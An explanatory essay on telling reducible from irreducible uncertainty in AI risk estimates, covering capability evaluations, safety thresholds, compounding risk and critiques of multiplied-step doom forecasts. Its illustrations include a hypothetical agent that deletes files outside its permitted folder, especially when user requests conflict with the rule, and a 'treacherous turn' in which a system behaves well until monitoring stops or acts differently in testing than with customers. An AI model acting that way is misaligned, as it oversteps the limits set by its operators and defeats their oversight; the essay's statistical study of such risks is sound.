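# Reducible and irreducible uncertainty in AI risk estimates

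## What the two labels mean

Estimates of the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) involve two kinds of uncertainty, which risk analysts call epistemic and aleatory (machine-learning researchers usually write "aleatoric"). Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data or a better model could in principle reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty is what an analyst treats as inherent randomness, and it remains even when the analyst knows everything the chosen model can use.

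Suppose one coin is known to be fair, and another is bent so that it lands on one side 80 percent of the time, but nobody knows which side. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50 percent for both coins. For the bent coin, this is the average of 80 percent and 20 percent.

Practicing with the fair coin before betting doesn't help a gambler. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, points out that however long people watch a fair coin, they will never be more or less than 50 percent sure of heads on the next toss. Practice with the bent coin helps right away. A single head raises the probability that the coin favors heads from 50 to 80 percent, and the chance of another head to 68 percent. If seven of the first ten tosses come up heads, the odds that the coin favors heads are 256 to 1, and the gambler should put the chance of heads on the next toss at just under 80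 percent. A thousand more tosses would not get the gambler past 80 percent, because the remaining 20 percent chance of tails is as much a matter of luck as the fair coin's tosses are.

So the fair coin carries only aleatory uncertainty, while the bent coin carries both kinds. Most real risks are like the bent coin.

Fully describing what the gambler knows about the bent coin takes a second-order distribution, which is a spread of probabilities over the true rate or chance of an event, rather than the single number "50 percent." This distribution gives a one-half probability that the chance of heads is 80 percent and a one-half probability that it is 20 percent. *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (2021) has nearly the same example, in which one of two coins with different chances of heads is in play and nobody knows which. For the fair coin, the whole distribution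 is at 50 percent. The more concentrated the distribution, the more certain the analyst is about the true rate, as *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) explains. After ten tosses, the bent coin's distribution is concentrated almost entirely on one value.

Both parts can be measured for the coins. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the variance of the next toss (the average squared distance from its mean) is 0.25 for both coins. For the fair coin, all of that is aleatory. For the bent coin, 0.16 (0.8 × 0.2) would remain even if the gambler knew the favored side. The other 0.09 is the variance of the second-order distribution, which practice tosses can remove. The gambler's uncertainty about the bent coin could therefore be called 36 percent epistemic (0.09 / 0.25).

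That figure depends on using variance to measure uncertainty, though. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, warns that it is "not at all obvious" how to quantify the epistemic part. One objection it raises to variance is that a uniform distribution does not get the highest score. Suppose the gambler picks up a third coin and considers every chance of heads from 0 to 100 percent equally plausible. This is close to complete ignorance about the coin, yet the variance is 0.083, slightly less than the bent coin's 0.09. Since the split depends on the measure even for coins, a percentage split for an AI risk estimate calls for some caution.

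### Who applies the label

The coins make the label look like a fact about the object, and some engineers talk about it that way. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, treat aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure under study and epistemic uncertainty as something that belongs to the observer. Their example is wind on a building. The gusts vary regardless of what anyone knows about them, but the engineer's statistics on them are based on limited historical records and improve as the records grow.

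*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) gives a more practical definition. Uncertainty is epistemic if the modeler sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining models, and aleatory otherwise. Under this definition, the label is a particular person's judgment about a particular model. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen use the labels to make clear which uncertainties could be reduced. This is probably the better definition for AI, where nobody has a settled account of which parts of the subject are random. One objection is that the distinction changes whenever the modeler changes the model.

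The National Academies' *Risk of Vessel Accidents and Spills in the Aleutian Islands* gives a simple test for borderline cases. Uncertainty is aleatory if repeating the same trial would produce a spread of results, and epistemic if every trial would give the same result, the true value. Uncertainty about how the bent coin will land is aleatory because the result varies between tosses, while uncertainty about which side it favors is epistemic because the answer is the same every time it is checked.

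Fox and Ulkumen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, apply the distinction to Barack Obama's decision to order the 2011 raid on a compound in Pakistan. Obama put the odds that Osama bin Laden was there at 55 to 45. Bin Laden either was in the compound or was not, so better intelligence could have changed those odds. Obama also worried that the operation might go wrong, as earlier presidents' operations had. If the same mission were run several times, it would succeed on some nights and fail on others, for example because of a mechanical fault. Fox and Ulkumen add that the success of the raid involved both kinds of uncertainty, since the planners could also have been wrong about how often such missions succeed.

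The distinction is nearly as old as probability theory. Fox and Ulkumen find both kinds of uncertainty in the work of Blaise Pascal, who calculated with Pierre de Fermat how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game of chance, and who later framed belief in God as a bet on a fact that is either true or false. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) traces "aleatory" to the Latin *alea*, a dice game, and "epistemic" to the Greek *episteme*, knowledge.

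Reliability engineers and risk analysts, especially those who studied nuclear plants and earthquakes, brought the terms "aleatory" and "epistemic" into practical use. Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022) trace part of this history in *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*. In the 1980s, the analysts Vesely and Rasmuson wrote of "physical variability" and "knowledge uncertainty". They divided knowledge uncertainty into uncertainty about a model's inputs, about which model is right, and about what every model leaves out. The aleatory/epistemic pair is now standard in US nuclear risk assessment, and many US Nuclear Regulatory Commission documents rely on it.

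### What people will decide

Neither label fits uncertainty about what people, companies or governments will decide, or "choice uncertainty", very well. For example, if a company releases a powerful AI model with strict safeguards, the harm that follows may depend partly on whether a rival will release a similar model without them.

Uncertainty about whether a rival company will release a model without safeguards may fit neither label. The National Academies classify the goals, motivations and capabilities of potential attackers as epistemic uncertainties and assign them to the intelligence agencies. This makes sense if the attackers already have a plan, because a spy can discover it. But if the rival's managers haven't decided, there is no decision to discover yet. Their decision isn't much like a coin toss either, because there is no stable rate at which this company, in this situation,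 releases models without safeguards.

Decisions can also react to predictions about them. In *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, Dessai and Hulme (2004) reviewed the difficulties of attaching probabilities to future climate change. The one they considered largely intractable was "reflexive" human behavior, meaning actions that information explicitly influences. A gambler's prediction has no effect on how a coin lands, but a regulator who reads that the rival will probably drop its safeguards may step in to prevent it, in which case the forecast helped cause its own failure.

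### Evaluations, forecasts and thresholds

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could enable severe harm. For example, testers might let a model try 50 times to break into a practice computer system, and it might succeed 10 times. The testers still don't know the model's true success rate on this task, but more attempts would narrow it down, so this uncertainty is reducible. Even if they knew the rate exactly, whether the next attempt succeeds would still be partly luck, and that uncertainty is irreducible.

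An AI risk forecast is a stated probability, range or date for a harmful outcome, or for an AI development that bears on one, for example "a 5 percent chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack blacks out a national power grid before 2035". Such numbers often come from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts and combining them. Unlike with coin tosses, there is no series of repeated trials to count. The 5 percent combines open questions (how good will models be at this?), chance (will somebody notice the intrusion in time?) and choices (will governments pay to protect their grids?), and a reader who sees only the figure can't separate them.

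A threshold is a level of capability or estimated risk at which a developer or regulator must act. A developer might promise to add safeguards before releasing any model whose success rate on the break-in task is above 25 percent. A model that succeeds in 10 of 50 attempts scores 20 percent, which is under the limit. But a model with a true success rate of 28 percent would score 20 percent or lower more than one time in ten. The developer could allow for this error by requiring a safety margin, which is a gap between the estimate and the limit. The right size for the margin may depend on whether more testing could shrink the error.

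### Three meanings of "reducible"

People often define "epistemic" uncertainty only as "reducible" uncertainty. But "reducible" can mean at least three different things, and an uncertainty can be reducible in one sense and not in the others.

The weakest claim is that an uncertainty is reducible in principle. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee used this sense in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (1997), an influential guide to estimating earthquake hazards at nuclear plants. The committee asked readers to imagine having thousands of years of earthquake records for a site. Epistemic uncertainty would then fall to nearly zero, but the strongest shaking in the coming year would remain uncertain. This example explains the concept well, but power companies can't wait that long for data.

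Saying that an uncertainty can be reduced before a decision is due is a stronger claim than saying it can be reduced at all. The National Academies discuss a detector that sometimes gives false alarms of an attack. Even with a good estimate of how often false alarms happen, nobody can tell on the spot whether today's alarm is false. Engineers can only test the detector further afterwards. Similarly, suppose an AI company must decide in two weeks whether to release a model, and it does not know how much the model would help a novice do dangerous laboratory work. A trial comparing novices with and without the model could answer that, but might take six months. The company must therefore treat the uncertainty as irreducible for this release, though the trial could reduce it in time for a later one.

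The third claim is that reducing the uncertainty is worth the cost. *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that in the coin problem and many others, the error of the best estimates shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples. After 50 break-in attempts with a 20 percent success rate, the standard error (the typical size of the error) is about 6 percentage points. Cutting it to 3 takes 200 attempts, and halving it again takes 800. The extra attempts could well change what the developer does if the threshold is 25 percent, but almost certainly not if it is 60 percent, in which case the money would be better spent elsewhere. Decision theorists use the term "value of information" for the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it.

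Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition sets no deadline or budget, so a modeler with a week and a modeler with a ten-year grant could both apply it honestly to the same uncertainty and label it differently. An evaluator who calls an uncertainty reducible should therefore say by when it could be reduced and how much that would cost.

Calling uncertainty "reducible" means that research could reduce it, but research sometimes increases it instead. The National Academies point out that more information can increase uncertainty by revealing sources of it that nobody had recognized. For example, a team trying to measure a model's success rate more precisely may discover that the rate doubles when someone rewords the instructions. The team should then report a wider range for the success rate, even though it knows more than before.

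Engineering may still reduce a risk when study cannot reduce the uncertainty about it, so "irreducible" is not a reason to do nothing, though it can sound like one. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) lists robustness, redundancy and design margins as the usual ways to manage randomness. The owner of the bent coin cannot learn how the next toss will land, but can swap the coin for another. Likewise, a developer who cannot predict which break-in attempt will succeed can still add a filter that makes every attempt less likely to succeed.

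People who publish dangerous-capability evaluations and AI risk forecasts could say how much of their uncertainty is epistemic, how much is aleatory, and which part research could reduce in time to matter. Whether they should depends on whether they can draw the line consistently enough for readers to rely on it, and on whether the labels would change what a funder or regulator does.

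## Whether the line between the two can be drawn

The strongest objection to labeling is that the label depends on the analyst's model and on what the analyst is willing to study.

Suppose a developer tells an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own with software tools) never to delete files outside its own folder. Evaluators run it 1,000 times on a cleanup task, and it deletes files outside the folder in 100 of the runs. The simplest statistical model gives every run the same 10 percent chance of such a deletion. The evaluators know that rate to within about 1 percentage point, so nearly all of their uncertainty about the next run is aleatory. The variance of that run's outcome is 0.09 (0.1 × 0.9).

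Someone then reads the prompts and finds that in 100 of the runs, the user's request conflicted with the rule, for example by asking the agent to free up more space than its folder took up. The agent broke the rule in 82 of those runs and in 18 of the other 900. A model that takes the prompt into account therefore predicts a violation rate of 82 percent for the runs with a conflict and 2 percent for the rest, and the average variance that remains is 0.032. So reading the prompts explains 64 percent of the variance that the evaluators had attributed to chance.

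Evaluators can also remove the remaining 36 percent. Language models usually pick each word using a pseudo-random number generator, which turns a starting value, the seed, into a fixed sequence of numbers. If the evaluators fix the seed, and the hardware and software behave identically each time, the same prompt leads to the same deletions on every run. The prompt and seed then determine whether the agent breaks the rule, so the aleatory variance is zero.

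The agent itself never changed. The result of the National Academies' repeated-trial test depends on whether "the same trial" means the same task, the same prompt or the same seed, so the test doesn't settle the matter either.

Refining the model leaves fewer runs for each estimate. The 82 percent rate rests on 100 runs rather than 1,000, so its standard error is about 4 points instead of 1. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* explains that extra features reduce aleatory uncertainty but increase epistemic uncertainty, because a richer model needs more data. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, adds that aleatory uncertainty falls only on average, so it can rise in individual cases. For example, a property that seems almost certain not to sell may turn out to be a Park Avenue penthouse, which moves the chance of a sale closer to 50 percent. Similarly, when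 an evaluator learns that a prompt conflicts with the rule, the variance for the agent rises from 0.09 to 0.15.

*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the distinction "a modeling decision about where to stop refining". *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) makes the same point about a fair die, whose roll is pure chance only until someone gathers more variables. Evaluators would have a good practical reason to stop refining at the prompt, since they usually can't know the seed of a customer's run in advance, but that could change.

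### The Bayesian objection

Many Bayesian statisticians would say that the seed example is the normal case. How a die lands follows from how someone throws it. On this view, "randomness" outside quantum physics is a name for causes nobody has tracked, so all uncertainty there lies in the observer. *It's all in your head* (2026) holds that uncertainty is personal and that probabilities express rational degrees of belief, even when the cause of the uncertainty is chance. Some engineers concede much of this. The reactor-safety study *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications* (Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson, 2012) says that outside the quantum domain irreducibility is more a matter of practicality than of principle. *Interpretation of probability in structural safety* (Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues, 2025) notes that engineers often call their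 failure probabilities "nominal" to stress that these depend on a model and on the available observations.

The Bayesians are probably right about dice and software, but this proves less than it seems to. A theorem by the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, which *It's all in your head* also uses, shows why. Suppose a gambler regards an endless series of coin tosses as exchangeable, meaning that the order of the results carries no information. The gambler's beliefs must then have the same form as beliefs about a coin with a fixed but unknown chance of heads, including a second-order distribution over that chance. So the gambler's beliefs contain a distinction between not knowing the chance and not knowing the next toss, even if nothing in the world is random. This requires only the judgment that the order doesn't matter. The evaluators made a similar judgment when they treated their 1,000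 runs as interchangeable, and gave it up when they read the prompts.

### Definitions that conflict

In the agent example, the label changed because the model changed, but machine-learning researchers have found that published definitions conflict even when the model stays fixed. In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) consider a learner that must predict a yes-or-no outcome and has concluded that the chance of "yes" is either 0 or 100 percent. For example, evaluators might conclude that in some untested situation the agent either always breaks the rule or never does, and give each possibility a probability of one half.

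Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by how much candidate models disagree call this the maximum. Their usual measure is mutual information, the entropy of the overall prediction minus the average entropy of the candidates' predictions. (Entropy measures unpredictability, and a 50–50 outcome has an entropy of 1 bit.) Here the overall prediction is 50–50, so it has an entropy of 1 bit, while each candidate model gives one outcome a probability of 100%, so its prediction has an entropy of 0 bits. The difference is 1 bit, the most possible for a yes-or-no question.

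Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by how many models still fit the data say it is nearly zero in the same situation, because the evaluators have ruled out every chance except two. By their measure, it is greatest when every chance is equally plausible, as with the gambler's third coin, where mutual information is only 0.28 bits. Kirchhof and colleagues also describe a group that measures epistemic uncertainty by distance from the training data. For that group, the answer would depend on how much data lies nearby.

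Mutual information measures how much finding the right model would improve the prediction, while the number of remaining models measures how much of the search is left. The improvement matters more for a release decision. A report that called epistemic uncertainty "low" because only two hypotheses remained would badly mislead a reader if one of them was that the agent always breaks the rule. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) shows that many competing measures follow from different choices of model and loss function (a rule for how bad each error is), so they need not contradict each other. A reader still has to know which model and loss function the evaluators chose.

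Kirchhof and colleagues find a similar disagreement over aleatory uncertainty. Suppose the evaluators fit a straight line to the relation between prompt length and violation rate, when the true relation is a curve. More runs will not remove the resulting error, so some researchers count it as aleatory. Others count it as epistemic because a better model would remove it. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that people who label such errors aleatory may miss chances to improve their predictions. This is a serious risk in AI evaluations because models of how agents behave are still crude.

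Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, concludes that an uncertainty is reducible only relative to a kind of data. The paper proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more training data removes, is inconsistent with its usual measure, mutual information. In Young's example, a hidden fact determines the outcome under one condition and has no effect under another, where the outcomes are fair coin flips. If all the data come from the coin-flip condition, the mutual information stays at 1 bit however much is collected, yet a single observation under the other condition reveals the fact. Evaluators could be in the same position with an agent that behaves differently in a test environment than in real use, since a million more test runs might tell them nothing about its behavior with real customers. Young also concludes that a single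 number for epistemic uncertainty conflates the need for more data with the need for different data.

Evidence also suggests that standard software can't separate the two kinds. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and others in which estimates of aleatory and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so the two gave nearly the same information. Kirchhof and the same two colleagues report in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts) that this held for all twelve methods tested. Young trained groups of neural networks on a problem where the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.37 nats (a nat is about 1.4 bits). Disagreement among the networks, a common estimate of epistemic uncertainty, fell from 0.23 to less than 0.001 nats during training. These results are a good reason to distrust automatic estimates, but they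 are weaker evidence against evaluators who run an agent many times, read the prompts and label the uncertainty by hand.

### Starting from the decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, would replace both labels. They argue that researchers want to talk about more than two things, including how uncertain a model's predictions are, how good those predictions are, how much it would help to have more data, and how spread out the data are. The word "aleatoric" alone refers to at least four quantities in the literature, which can all have different values: the entropy that would remain in the predictions after infinite data, the spread in the training data, the spread in the data used to check the model, and the average entropy of the candidate models.

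Their replacement starts with a decision. Somebody must choose an action *a* without knowing the truth *z*, and a loss function *ℓ(a, z)* gives the cost of each action in each case. The uncertainty is the loss that this person expects, under their own beliefs, from the best available action:

*h* = min over *a* of E[*ℓ(a, z)*]

The decision determines which measure of uncertainty to use. If the action is to name a single number and the loss is the squared error, *h* is the variance. If the action is to state a probability for every outcome and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the outcome that occurs, *h* is the entropy.

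For the agent that either always or never breaks the rule, suppose the developer loses 10 by releasing it if it always does, and 2 by holding it back if it never does. The other two combinations cause no loss. At even odds, the expected loss is 5 for releasing the agent and 1 for holding it back, so holding it back is the best action and the uncertainty is 1. A test that revealed the truth would lower the uncertainty to 0, so all of it is reducible by that test. More runs in an uninformative test environment would not lower it at all. If holding the agent back never caused a loss, the uncertainty would be 0 before any test, because the developer could avoid every loss without learning anything.

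In general, the reducible part is how much the expected loss would fall with more data, and the irreducible part is the loss that would remain after infinite data. The split depends on the loss function, on how the person learns from data and on which data they gather. Since nobody has infinite data, Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest paying less attention to the split and estimating how much a realistic amount of new data would help. That estimate requires predicting the new data, which is hard when there is little information to base the prediction on.

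For a developer with one decision to make, this approach is better than two labels. It is harder to use in a published evaluation, because a regulator, an insurer and a customer all face different losses. But the evaluators could publish their second-order distribution, describe what further tests might show, and let each reader apply their own losses.

### A test on a reactor pipe

Defenders of the labels can reply that a relative label may still be useful. Speed is relative too, but speed limits work because everybody measures speed relative to the road. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the two terms convey the rough intention behind an estimate, and ask people who use them to define them. Alamri and colleagues cite work by Sale and others, who defend the distinction and attribute its problems to the current mathematics. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a practical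 reason to keep the distinction, while noting that the boundary is less clear for agents. An agent should ask the user to clarify an ambiguous request, but when it lacks a fact, it should look the fact up or defer to somebody else.

This reply is weaker if an analyst's conclusions change with debatable choices of label. Unwin and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) tested whether they do. They modeled a weld in a reactor pipe that can crack from stress and corrosion, and calculated the pressure at which it would rupture after 60 years. Many of the inputs are uncertain, and it isn't obvious how to label them. One is the stress that welding leaves in the metal. It varies from weld to weld, which suggests that the uncertainty is aleatory. But any particular weld has a single value that somebody could try to measure, so the uncertainty could also be epistemic.

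The PNNL team ran the model under eight classifications. In one, all the main inputs were aleatory, in another they were all epistemic, and in five they were a mixture. In the last, two inputs varied at random but the team was unsure of their distributions. Each case used a nested simulation, which samples the two kinds of uncertainty separately, and took 9 million calculations.

The labels made almost no difference when the team pooled all the calculated pressures, but they made a large difference when it kept the two kinds of uncertainty apart. For the separated analysis, the team averaged the rupture pressure over the aleatory inputs and calculated the level this average would exceed with 95 percent probability. That level differed by more than 30 megapascals between classifications, about twice the pipe's operating pressure of 15.5 megapascals. The results fell into two clusters, depending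 on the label for the welding stress. Variation in this stress is averaged out if it is labeled aleatory but remains in the final range if it is labeled epistemic.

Unwin and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes in the distinction may need a more consistent and defensible basis for applying it. *On the separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* (2016) similarly warns that separating the two kinds of uncertainty in a nested simulation can lead people to misread the bounds on an estimated probability.

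The PNNL study's figure of 30 megapascals doesn't apply to other problems, because the study used one simplified model and set several input ranges at the published value plus or minus 10 percent. The pattern should still apply, because it comes from the averaging. An AI developer who reports only the overall probability that the next run will cause harm doesn't need to label uncertainties as reducible or irreducible. But if a developer claims to be "95 percent sure that the average rate of harm is below 1 percent", readers need to know which uncertainties the developer chose to average over.

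### What a label has to state

A statement such as "the uncertainty is 60 percent epistemic" therefore means very little on its own. Evaluators need to state which model the label is relative to and what information that model uses, as well as the decision date and the studies that could be finished by then. Given Young's result, they should also say whether those studies would collect more of the same data or a different kind.

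The evaluators of the file-deleting agent could write that they predict violations from the type of prompt and treat differences between runs of the same prompt as chance. For prompts that conflict with the rule, they estimate a violation rate of 82 percent, with a standard error of 4 points. Another 300 runs with such prompts would halve that error before the release decision in two weeks. No number of test runs would show whether the agent behaves the same way with customers' real files, and a limited trial with customers would take three months. If a critic objected to treating differences between runs as chance, for example because the developer controls the seed, the evaluators could check whether the developer does control it.

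## How the label changes a calculated risk

Suppose an AI system has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in its first month of use, and a company wants to run it for five years. Even if the system doesn't change, the chance of a catastrophe over those 60 months could be anywhere from 5 to 95 percent, depending on what the company is uncertain about.

### Three systems with the same first-month risk

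The 95 percent figure comes from treating each month's risk as independent. The system has a 95 percent chance of getting through January without a catastrophe and, if it does, the same chance of getting through February. Its chance of getting through both is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent. Its chance of getting through 60 months is 0.95^60, or just under 5 percent, which leaves about a 95 percent chance of catastrophe.

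Now suppose the system is either perfectly safe or certain to cause a catastrophe as soon as someone turns it on, and the company is 95 percent sure it is safe. The risk in the first month is again 5 percent, but it is still 5 percent over 60 or 600 months, because a system that gets through the first day must be safe. Running 60 copies side by side wouldn't add risk either, whereas 60 copies of the fresh-draw system that fail independently would raise the risk to 95 percent within a month.

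Many real cases probably lie in between. The company might think that the system has a constant monthly rate of catastrophe but not know the rate. Its beliefs about the rate then form a second-order distribution. A convenient example is Beta(1,19), which results from treating every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible and then observing 18 safe months. Low rates are more plausible than high ones, and the mean rate is 1/20, or 5 percent again.

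Under this distribution, every safe month adds one to the bottom of the fraction. The risk is 1/20 in the first month, 1/21 in the second if the first was safe, 1/22 in the third, and so on. The chance of getting through all 60 months is therefore

19/20 × 20/21 × 21/22 × … × 78/79 = 19/79

because each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. (For *n* months, the result is 19/(19 + *n*).) This is 24 percent, so the five-year risk is 76 percent.

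| What the company believes | Risk in month 1 | Risk over 60 months | Risk in month 61, after 60 safe months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every month is a fresh draw at a known rate | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| The monthly rate is constant but unknown | 5% | 76% | 1.25% |
| The system is either safe or immediately fatal | 5% | 5% | 0% |

Uncertainty about the monthly rate lowers the five-year risk because a rate above 5 percent can add little to a risk that is already 95 percent, while a rate below 5 percent can reduce it substantially. At a monthly rate of 9 percent, the five-year risk would be 99.7 percent, while at 1 percent it would be only 45 percent. A company that considers those two rates equally likely should expect a five-year risk of about 72 percent. Compounding the average monthly rate as if it were known therefore overstates the long-run risk, provided that the true rate is constant.

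### Independence

Multiplying 0.95 by itself 60 times is justified if the months are independent, meaning that a safe January doesn't change the chance of a safe February. It's a reasonable first guess that aleatory risk compounds this way and epistemic risk doesn't, but the label alone doesn't establish independence.

A risk that arises from chance isn't necessarily independent from one period of use to the next. Suppose that random events during training give 5 percent of systems of some type dangerous goals, and that those systems act on their goals immediately. A company that can't control or predict the random events would call this risk aleatory. But chance determines each system's goals only once, before the system is turned on, so running it for longer doesn't increase the risk.

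Risk from missing knowledge can also accumulate over repeated use. Suppose that a well-meaning model gives disastrous answers to 1 percent of possible questions. Those questions are fixed, and researchers could in principle find them, so uncertainty about whether a given question is one of them is epistemic. Yet someone who asks 100 unrelated questions has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one disastrous answer.

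A reader who learns only that a monthly risk is "mostly aleatory" therefore can't work out the yearly risk. Evaluators would do better to say whether a single cause could make every month safe or every month dangerous, because in the examples above that matters more than the label.

### Learning from a safe record

How much the company should learn from 60 safe months also depends on what it believed beforehand. If it considered the system either safe or immediately fatal, it could conclude after the first day that the system was safe, and the later months added no evidence. If it didn't know the monthly rate of failure, the 60 months lower its estimate of the risk in the next month from 5 percent to 1.25 percent.

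If the company was sure that each month was a fresh draw at 5 percent, it has been lucky and should expect the same 5 percent next month. Few people would keep believing in that rate, though, because a system with a 5 percent monthly risk would last five years less than one time in 20. The company should start to suspect that the rate was never 5 percent and that it was probably less certain about the rate than it had claimed.

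A safe record is much weaker evidence about a system that could behave well until conditions change. Suppose the original 5 percent consists of a 4 percent chance that the system is immediately fatal and a 1 percent chance that it will do nothing harmful until its operators stop monitoring it. One safe month rules out the first possibility. The chance of the delayed harm rises slightly, from 1 percent to about 1.04 percent, and another 60 safe months won't lower it if the monitoring continues. AI safety researchers call this kind of switch from safe to harmful behavior a "treacherous turn". The problem can also arise without bad intentions, since a fault that only matters under heavy load would leave a clean record until the load increased.

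Risk can also fall because the system itself gets safer with time. Engineers who deploy software often find that most failures come right after they turn on new code. The monthly risk then drops even if everybody knew the pattern in advance, whereas with the unknown constant rate, only the company's knowledge changes. A single safe record is consistent with both explanations, so it can't show which one is right.

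Researchers who study how AI agents fail at long tasks have faced the same ambiguity. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a roughly constant chance of failing for each minute that a human would need to do the task. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success, so an agent that completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks would complete 64 percent of two-hour tasks. In later analyses, Ord and others concluded that the failure rate declines as a task goes on.

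Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the success curves can't support that conclusion. A mixture of tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve, because the long tasks that agents complete are mostly ones with low failure rates. The risk in the example above falls from 1/20 to 1/80 for the same reason.

Running the same task several times can help show whether an agent's failures come from chance or from differences between tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of a certain length. If each run has an independent 50 percent chance of success, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25 percent of the time. If the agent always completes the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest, both runs will succeed 50 percent of the time. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian on data from METR, an organization that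 measures what AI agents can do. In 83 percent of cases, all of an agent's runs at a task had the same result, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent. So much of the apparent luck in an agent's success rate comes from differences between tasks, which people could study.

Some of the agreement might come from infrastructure problems shared by runs launched together. Zhao tries to allow for this by comparing runs from different batches. In one release of the data, the results suggest that the failure rate rises during a task for the five frontier models tested, but only under assumptions that can't be verified from the data. In another release, the result depends on how the testers obtained the human times.

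Although nobody can rerun a catastrophe, a developer can rerun tasks on which an agent sometimes causes minor damage and find out whether the damage is spread across all tasks or concentrated in a few.

### Multiplying uncertain steps

The calculation so far multiplies probabilities over months, but AI risk forecasts more often multiply them over the steps that lead to a catastrophe. The best-known example is a 2021 report in which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith splits the path to an AI catastrophe before 2070 into six steps and estimates a total risk of about 5 percent.

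In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates (2022) argued that forecasts like this mislead people because they ignore uncertainty about the steps. He asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each of six similar steps, assuming somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. The average answers ranged from 97 percent, for strong incentives to use such systems, to 57 percent, for misbehaving AI gaining enough power to disempower humanity. The product of the six averages is 18.7 percent.

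Bates then applied a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used in 2018 to explain the apparent absence of aliens. For each step, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random, then multiplied the six answers. It did this 5,000 times. About half of the resulting forecasts were below 3 percent, and their geometric mean was 1.6 percent, which became the headline figure. (A geometric mean multiplies *n* values and takes the *n*th root. Bates applied it to the odds and converted the result back into a probability.)

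Multiplying uncertain probabilities does skew the results toward low numbers. Four steps at 60 percent and one at 10 percent multiply to about 1 percent, and even a certain sixth step can't raise that product. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10 or 90 percent. The four equally likely products are 1, 9, 9 and 81 percent. Three of the four are below 10 percent, so one could truthfully say that the risk is "probably low". But the chance of a catastrophe is the mean of the four, 25 percent, which is also the result of giving each step a probability of 50 percent and multiplying. If the steps are independent, uncertainty about their probabilities doesn't change the chance of a catastrophe.

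The same is true of Bates's survey. The ordinary mean of his simulated forecasts is about 9.7 percent, and so is the product of the ordinary means of the six steps. (His 18.7 percent is higher because he also averaged the odds geometrically for each step, which gave near-certain answers more weight.) The drop to 1.6 percent therefore comes from the choice of average. As a betting probability, 1.6 percent is too low, because about 5 percent of the simulated forecasts were 50 percent or higher, and those alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the mean.

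Geometric means of odds are useful for pooling forecasts from different people about the same event. Bates, however, interprets the simulated forecasts as worlds we might live in, and the chance of an event across possible worlds is an ordinary mean. He has replied that he cares more about the distribution than any average. That's fair, but it is hard to know what his distribution represents. One respondent's "50 percent" may be like the fair coin's and another's like the bent coin's. The survey recorded the same answer for both, so it measured disagreement between people, not how much of each person's uncertainty more research could remove.

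Mixing answers from different people causes another problem. Suppose an optimist gives 10 percent for each of six steps and a pessimist gives 99 percent. The optimist's total is one in a million, the pessimist's is 94 percent, and their average is 47 percent. If a computer picks between their answers separately at each step, the average total falls to under 3 percent. That is valid only if being wrong about one step is no evidence of being wrong about the next. Bates concedes that his method fails when the steps are correlated. When he multiplied each respondent's own six answers instead, the ordinary mean was about 17 percent.

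The most important objection is to the model's structure. Carlsmith's model requires six things to go wrong, and Erik Jenner argued in response to the essay that using only a model like this biases the result compared with considering a wider range. Reversing the two-step example shows why. If *avoiding* a catastrophe takes two steps, each with a probability of 10 or 90 percent, the same arithmetic gives a 25 percent chance of survival and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Giving the two structures equal weight puts the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent. Refining the step probabilities could not show which structure is right.

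In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) criticizes "linear" models of AI risk. He argues that for someone with no reason to favor either outcome, the relations between layers of protection make the probability of doom higher than it first seems. For example, if two safeguards each have a 50 percent chance of failing, both fail 25 percent of the time if their failures are independent, but 50 percent of the time if the same flaw causes both failures.

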